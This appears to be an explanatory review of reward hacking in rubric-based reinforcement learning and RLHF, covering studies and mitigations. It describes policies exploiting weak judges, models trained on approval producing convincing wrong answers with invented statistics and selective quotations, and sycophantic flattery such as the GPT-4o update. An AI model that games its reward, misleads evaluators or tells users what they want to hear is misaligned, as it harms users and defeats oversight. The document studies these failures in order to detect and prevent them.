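A rubric score can be wrong because the judge model credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in a study at Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge, from a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) to a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training.

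At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
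|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

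Part of the starting rate of 39% is chance rather than reward hacking, because a judge that marks inconsistently will newly credit some criteria whatever the policy has learned. The rate could also rise because real improvements run out and chance makes up a larger share of the new credits. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, and the HealthBench score fell, so the answers did get worse by a rubric from outside the training data. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

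Agreement with experts, measured before training, understated the difference between the judges. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as the strong one. Over the four training runs, it wrongly credited about seven times as many. If a developer accepts a judge because it agrees with experts 83% of the time, that figure comes from answers written before any model was trained against the judge.

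Across 53,447 wrong credits, Mahmoud and colleagues found three recurring errors. The examples here apply them to the man with the cold:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). The rubric asks for the warning symptoms and how soon to act on them. The answer lists the symptoms only, and the judge credits it in full.
- *Treating something implied as stated* (34.6%). The rubric asks the model to advise against antibiotics. The answer says that a virus causes colds, and the judge fills in the rest.
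- *Matching the topic instead of the claim* (29.4%). The rubric asks for the temperature at which he should call a doctor. The answer discusses fever in general.

The strong judge made these errors less often, but in almost the same proportions. Every judge already had instructions to count a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer met every part, so clearer instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

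Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of these answers and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content, they credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content lowered the share credited by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit.

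### A warning sign inside the policy

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. Their *self-internalisation gap* compares the policy with itself. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Then they measure how probable the same policy finds those answers when it cannot see the rubric:

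gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

A token with a probability of 0.5 when the rubric is visible and 0.4 when it isn't contributes log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric gets closer to what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of that score's peak. Under the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end of the run, long after the panel's score had peaked. The developer could therefore have used the gap, but not the reward, to decide when to stop. But the gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a poor rubric.

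### High marks for worse answers

The medical model trained with the strong judge shows why that limit matters. The panel of three models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

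The more likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. The judge's errors explain little of this, since the panel also favoured the trained model when it applied the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that a statement was true. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The rubric score still rose by about 13 points because the first kind carried most of the weight.

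Faults are hard to list in advance, as Gunjal and colleagues noted about their pitfalls. If an answer to the man with the cold adds ten more symptoms, two more disclaimers and the doses of four medicines, it may gain credit for each addition. If one dose is wrong, the answer loses nothing unless the rubric checks that dose. The trained models' answers did grow longer and contain more claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not retrain with more weight on faults to see whether the decline went away.

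The pattern also affects how to interpret the HealthBench gains that many studies of medical training report. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written criteria goes to things an answer should contain, and judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on HealthBench too. A higher HealthBench score is good evidence that answers cover more of what physicians listed, but weaker evidence that a physician would prefer to have a patient receive those answers.

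However, the reference judges are themselves models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts and found that it agreed with them on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other. This supports the exploitation rates, but it does not validate the panel's preferences when it has no rubric, and no clinician confirmed that the longer answers were worse. A doctor might accept a wordy answer that mentions a symptom the short one left out, though probably not one with more false statements. The panel may also overlook the same errors as the training judges, and so miss some of the exploitation.

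### Stronger judges and checks for evidence

Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one is the best-supported remedy. It cut the exploitation rate by more than half and reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a stronger judge costs more to run, and a judge has to mark every practice answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its reference judge costs 20 times as much as the cheap judge used in training.

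Fan and Yoon instead have the judge score, for each criterion, whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Their full method, which also revises the rubric and its weights during training, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 10.6 under ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, so they contributed only part of the gain. A GRPO variant without any of these additions scored higher, at 13.3, and each result comes from a single training run.

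### Stopping early

Yang and colleagues tracked medical and science models during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the models' answers on benchmarks outside the training data. Claude's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Claude's score for the science model fell 22 points from its peak. By the end, the science model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the length limit.

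They compared ordinary training with *rubric dropout*, which ignores a random part of the rubric at each step. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Medical, best checkpoint | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
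| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Yang and colleagues use these figures to argue for dropout, but the figures support early stopping at least as well. The science model trained on the full rubric scored 67.5% at its best checkpoint, ten points above the best dropout model's average later in training. A developer who can find that checkpoint keeps most of the benefit without changing the reward.

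Finding the right point to stop training requires a trustworthy measure from outside the training loop. Marking a few hundred answers with a better judge every 20 steps is affordable, even when using that judge throughout training isn't. Developers who have no better judge may be able to use the self-internalisation gap instead. In medicine, clinicians could mark a small sample of answers at each checkpoint, though none of these studies tried this. Early stopping also doesn't undo any harmful behaviour the policy has learned by the time its average score peaks.

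### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout makes shortcuts less reliable by leaving a different 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", repeat across prompts, and a policy can satisfy that one everywhere by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. With dropout, this trick earns reward only some of the time. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge marks the full rubric anyway, so the method requires no extra grading.

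Dropping some of the criteria slowed the decline at every model size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters for at least one of the two dropout rates, except for a tie for the smallest medical model at 50%. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. Dropping 60% of the criteria, however, did slightly worse than dropping none.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and it improved the results further. On average, dropout leaves the relative rewards unchanged and only adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage rests on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout works, not as an established mechanism. Dropout cannot supply a requirement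 missing from the rubric.

### Dropping unreliable criteria

A more selective approach removes the criteria that the judge cannot mark consistently. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the judge mark each of 16 answers five times on every criterion. If one answer passes all five times and another never passes, the criterion separates them reliably, but if one passes three times and the other twice, the difference is probably noise. The method keeps a criterion when stable differences between answers probably account for at least half of the variation in their average marks, which is the same idea as the intraclass correlation for human raters. Developers can also exempt criteria from removal, as a hospital might for those about dangerous prescriptions.

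On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria gave unstable signals during training. Filtering them out raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 49.7% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.7% to 74.3%, averaged over three runs. The comparison models also used five marks per criterion, so the gain comes from the filtering, not the extra marking. Scores also rose on finance and law tasks. Three human experts checked 100 samples from each of two benchmarks and agreed with more than 95% of the filtered verdicts.

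But a judge can be consistently wrong. One that always credits an answer for mentioning fever, whatever the criterion requires, would pass this filter every time. Yin and colleagues found that making the judge always choose its most likely verdict made it more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%. They compared final scores and did not track a proxy against a reference over a long run, so their results show that cleaner rewards produce better models, but not that filtering prevents over-optimisation.

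The two studies also got opposite results for POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. Yang and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain rubric, with a medical score late in training of 27.0% against 28.2%. Yin and colleagues found that it did better, with 47.7% against 46.2% on HealthBench. One possible reason is that they used different judges. Yang and colleagues used a weak judge, so the criteria on which answers differed may have been the ones the policy was learning to exploit. Yin and colleagues used a strong judge and averaged its marks. No one has yet tested POW3R under both judges with everything else the same.

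### Planting a known fault

In all these studies, the researchers have to infer what the policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the fault themselves in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge marks the answer against the rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contains a chosen feature, which may be particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the policy starts doing the task worse to get the bonus.

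A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Hacking began as early as step 68, for blessings in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following test. It began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the exploited feature, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the answers. This suggests that developers of medical models should watch first for too much of what good answers already contain, such as disclaimers and expressions of sympathy.

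Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without knowing which fault they had planted. Its best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six, because a flattering answer looks normal until someone compares it with earlier ones. The comparison included only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it didn't measure the rate of false alarms. Each run also had only one planted fault, while a judge in ordinary use has many that nobody knows in advance.

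## Can a model win approval without meeting the standard?

A better reward model or judge copies the raters' verdicts with fewer errors, but it doesn't correct errors in the verdicts. Most of the Bangalore participants accepted antibiotics for a cold, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would reward antibiotics too. Raters who know the subject can also approve answers that fail the standard when checking takes a long time. A policy trained on their approval then learns to produce such answers.

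### The summariser that copied

Models won approval without meeting the standard in one of the first projects to train language models on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarise Reddit posts and another to summarise news articles. Raters preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the models were copying whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

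Copying the text's first three sentences, which requires no training, did even better. Raters preferred these summaries to those of the model trained on human feedback 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. On this explanation, the raters followed their instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. The starting model sometimes copied, those summaries were accurate, and training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. A model that had first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

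The researchers did not think this could explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because doing so is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They did not notice this at the time, partly because labels arrived continuously while the model trained. But they did not report how accurate the human-written summaries were, so accuracy may explain more of the preference than they thought.

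If the instructions left a gap, a developer can rewrite them, but if the raters took a shortcut, the developer has to supervise them. Either way, the win rates could not reveal the problem, because the raters who judged the finished model came from the same pool as those who had trained it.

### Wrong answers that look right

Copying is easy to notice once someone looks for it. A wrong answer with a good argument behind it is harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes such answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

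- *Question answering.* The model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, recruited on Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- *Programming.* The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

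The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program. Evaluators then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

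| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' outputs more correct. Evaluators who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong on more than half the questions, which is worse than chance. Less effort does not explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

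The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it kept its argument consistent and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its programs also became harder to read, and one wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the experiment. They found that the code cut each passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly,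 though it could still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

They conclude that the missing text explains all the reward hacking they saw in the original set-up, but their further test does not support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. The answers could still have become more persuasive while accuracy stayed flat, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. No one seems to have published a repeat with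 human evaluators since.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say many developers have to cut long texts to save computing power. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics' complaint is fair, because the original article mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

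The challenge applies less to the programming result. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect.

The experiment still shows that real people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a reward that cannot check the facts, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. Its conditions are plausible in professional fields. A contractor who rates a specialised cardiology answer without medical training or a guideline to consult is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage.

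### Length, bold text and confidence

Raters who cannot check an answer in the time they have may go by what they can see at a glance. A large recent measurement comes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government on which users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes, allowing for which model wrote each answer and for several features of presentation at once. These are the associations with a difference of one standard deviation in each feature:

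| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning if otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small on any single vote, but training can make a model almost always produce a feature that only a slight majority prefers. They are also not necessarily biases, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text may help a reader find the main point. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the site's ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside tests did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better.

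*RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller study, similarly found that people's ratings of ten models correlated at 0.78 with the median length of the models' answers and at 0.73 with their progress on benchmarks. Ten models are too few to separate the effects of length and progress. List items were more strongly associated with votes than bold text or length were. In the French data, however, lists hardly mattered after adjustment, so the appeal of a format seems to vary with the audience and the questions.

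People may not know that length sways them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what participants said they valued in a chatbot with the answers they rated highly. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, and the survey of priorities had not asked about it. But the measured features explained only a modest part of people's choices. When both answers came from the same model, weights based on earlier ratings predicted the preferred one 54.8% of the time.

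There is less direct evidence about confidence. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved assertive but flawed answers. Instructions can also push raters towards hedged answers, as OpenAI's request for humility apparently did with InstructGPT.

Reward models can exaggerate people's preferences as well as copy them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Reward models differed from human preferences by more than 50% on vagueness and jargon, but by only about 15% on structure such as lists. Length and sycophancy fell in between. Judge models also had stronger preferences than people, especially for vague and sycophantic answers.

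Developers can correct the reward for length, but the policy may then learn to exploit another feature that raters like. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes, so developers should measure both before and after the correction. The paper also cites work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

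### From agreeable ratings to an agreeable model

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If the man with the cold writes that he probably needs antibiotics, a sycophantic chatbot agrees with him. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in all five chatbots they tested. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

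To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used those comparisons to predict which answer raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

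Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

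Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a preference for agreeable answers is not necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a judge model to record whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer endorsed it, across three public sets of human preferences. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

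| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment favoured agreement with the user less when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena's users favoured it more in such cases, and their preference for agreement also roughly doubled when the stakes were high. This may be partly because they were voting on answers to their own questions.

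*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight leaning like this changes a model's behaviour. Under light training, a model agrees with a false belief more often if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections, and less often if they receive a lower one. Suppose the starting model agrees with the man about antibiotics 20% of the time, and can give only one agreeing answer and one correction. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the reward gap is 0.20, and the best policy at β = 0.1 agrees 65% of the time. If 45% prefer it, the best policy agrees only 3% of the time.

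The researchers measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took many factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This fits the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

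Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They have not tested this, though the Chatbot Arena figures for invalid moral claims are consistent with it. However, the datasets differ in many other ways.

Rubrics can introduce the same bias without any human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 desirable-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After GRPO training on rubrics like this, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics rewarded the opposite values. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values had mixed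 effects. Still, a team writing a rubric for empathy in mental health care should check that it also rewards correction.

Training on approval does not make sycophancy inevitable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The rate also depends on the prompt. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised it in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points.

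### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

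This account is plausible and matches the evidence on preferences, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. The company has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but their approval could not reveal a fault that consisted of pleasing users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

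OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Sources, time and expertise

Showing raters the evidence does not always stop them from approving errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. They had three minutes, which is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and some of the model's quotations were real but selective. Because every evaluator had the passage, the experiment cannot show how much it helped. A rater checking a paracetamol dose would probably get more help from the relevant line of a dosing table than from the full prescribing manual.

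Access to sources more clearly helps when rewards are automated. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy reached 72% after training with the full passage but stayed near chance after otherwise similar training with the text cut. The policy and the reward model both had the full text restored, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

More time should help evaluators, but none of these studies varied the time limit to measure how much. Three to five people working without a limit produced the answer key for the reading questions, so careful readers can find the right answers. Ten minutes was evidently not enough for the programmers, who used over nine minutes on average and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

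Expertise helps when the expert can recognise the error, as with antibiotics for a cold, but expert judgements are imperfect. *JudgmentBench* had practising lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When comparing two documents, the lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Scoring each document against a rubric matched the intended order only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long. Some of the lawyers' choices that went against this order may still have been sound, because the researchers set the quality levels through their instructions to the model, which may not always have produced a better document.

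The GPT-4o case also suggests that expert judgement protects users only if the developer is willing to act on it. Some of OpenAI's experts sensed a problem, but they could not point to a measurement that showed it, and the company overruled them.

### Critiques from other models

A second model can point out possible errors before the rater decides. Wen and colleagues list forms of help that include critiques, generated test cases, breaking a task into parts, and debates in which two models argue for different answers. Studies they cite report that model-written critiques help catch bugs in code and that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers.

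They add that researchers have rarely tested these aids on errors that look convincing, the kind that matters most here. A critic may also share the raters' weaknesses, because judge models favour vague and sycophantic answers even more than people do. A developer could test a critic by planting errors that raters usually miss, such as a doubled dose in a kind and well-organised answer, and measuring how many more the raters catch with its help. The test should include correct answers too, because a critic that objects to everything would lead raters to reject good advice.

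Researchers can also correct the reward directly. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers chosen using these scores were less sycophantic than those chosen without the request, but still fell well short of what a perfect judge of truth would have chosen.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the reward gap and keep agreement at the starting model's 20%. They prove that, for each prompt, their method changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising, but they have not trained a model with it. The method also requires a reliable way to tell that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, which in medicine takes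 much of the expertise the raters lacked.

### Checking what happened afterwards

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness instead of human approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than those of models trained on predicted human approval. This is good evidence for checking the outcome when the task is code with thorough tests or questions with known answers.

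Most professional advice has no answer key, so a developer would have to wait and ask the user how it turned out. After a week, the user may know whether a legal letter worked or whether a pupil passed the test. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating this hindsight as part of RLHF. That would avoid the wait, but it would depend on how well the simulation predicts what happens. OpenAI plans to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a weaker check because people can stay satisfied with bad advice.

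The man with the cold would probably be one of them. Colds get better without treatment, so a week after taking antibiotics he would feel well and might give the chatbot a thumbs-up. His recovery doesn't show whether the advice was good. To show that the drugs made no difference, researchers have to compare many patients who took antibiotics with many who did not, and clinical guidelines already draw on such comparisons. For this question, the guideline is a better source of reward than the patient's later report.

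## What goes wrong over repeated rounds of feedback?

When training lasts for months, a guideline can go out of date, and the graders' standards and the rubric can change too. Suppose clinicians pass 60% of a chatbot's answers about colds in January and 65% in June, after several rounds of training. The model may have improved by five points, by fifteen while the clinicians grew stricter, or not at all while someone made the rubric easier to satisfy.

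| What moved | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Every answer now lists warning symptoms, where one in five did before | Old answers still get their old marks, but an earlier reward model predicts choices between new answers less well |
| The raters' severity | Clinicians who used to accept a vague "see a doctor if it gets worse" now mark it down | The same raters, using the same criteria, mark old answers higher or lower across the board |
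| The written criteria | The rubric now also asks how soon to act on each symptom | Marks shift on one criterion from the date of an edit, or raters cite a requirement that isn't in the document |
| The field's standard | A revised guideline changes the temperature at which to call a doctor | Marks shift only on questions the guideline covers, and raters can point to the revision |

A developer can use these signs only after keeping old answers together with their marks.

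### Why an old reward model misjudges new answers

A reward model learns from comparisons of an earlier policy's answers. If most of those answers left out the warning symptoms, many comparisons depended on whether an answer listed them. After training, every answer lists them. Clinicians now have to choose between a list ordered by urgency and one that puts the urgent symptom in the middle, and the old comparisons contain little evidence about that choice. Engineers call this mismatch between the old and new answers *distribution shift*.

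In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used existing human comparisons to test whether a policy was exploiting errors in its reward model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training scored it higher. Such a gap suggests that the policy has learned to exploit that reward model's errors, but the test can miss errors that both reward models share.

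Fresh comparisons help, but they are harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices between answers from their early models, 70% between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the fall to good answers being harder to tell apart. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain it, because the final reward model had trained on all three kinds of comparison.

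### Offline, continuous or in batches

Raters can judge only the starting model's answers (*offline* collection) or the current policy's answers throughout training (*continuous* collection). Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during each continuous run, starting over each time with all the labels collected so far, and paused training whenever labeling fell behind schedule.

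For Reddit posts, raters preferred the continuous version's summaries 71% of the time according to the article's text, but 64% according to its results table. Both figures favour continuous collection, but they are weak evidence that its summaries were better, because the raters liked copied sentences.

Quality control suffered over repeated rounds. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test items with known answers, using summaries written by the starting model. At first, raters could not tell these items from real work. As the policy changed, its summaries stopped resembling those in the test items, and an attentive rater could have spotted the tests and rated only those carefully.

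With *batched* collection, raters judge a large set of answers between training runs. This gives developers time to remove careless work before it reaches the reward model, and to write new test items from the current policy's answers. Large batches are also cheaper because updating a language model is expensive, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points out. However, the reward model stays frozen during each run, so the policy can exploit its errors until the next batch arrives.

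Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. To check that the benefit of these updates did not come simply from more data, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons came mostly from early models. The second's were split evenly among early models, best-of-several answers and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

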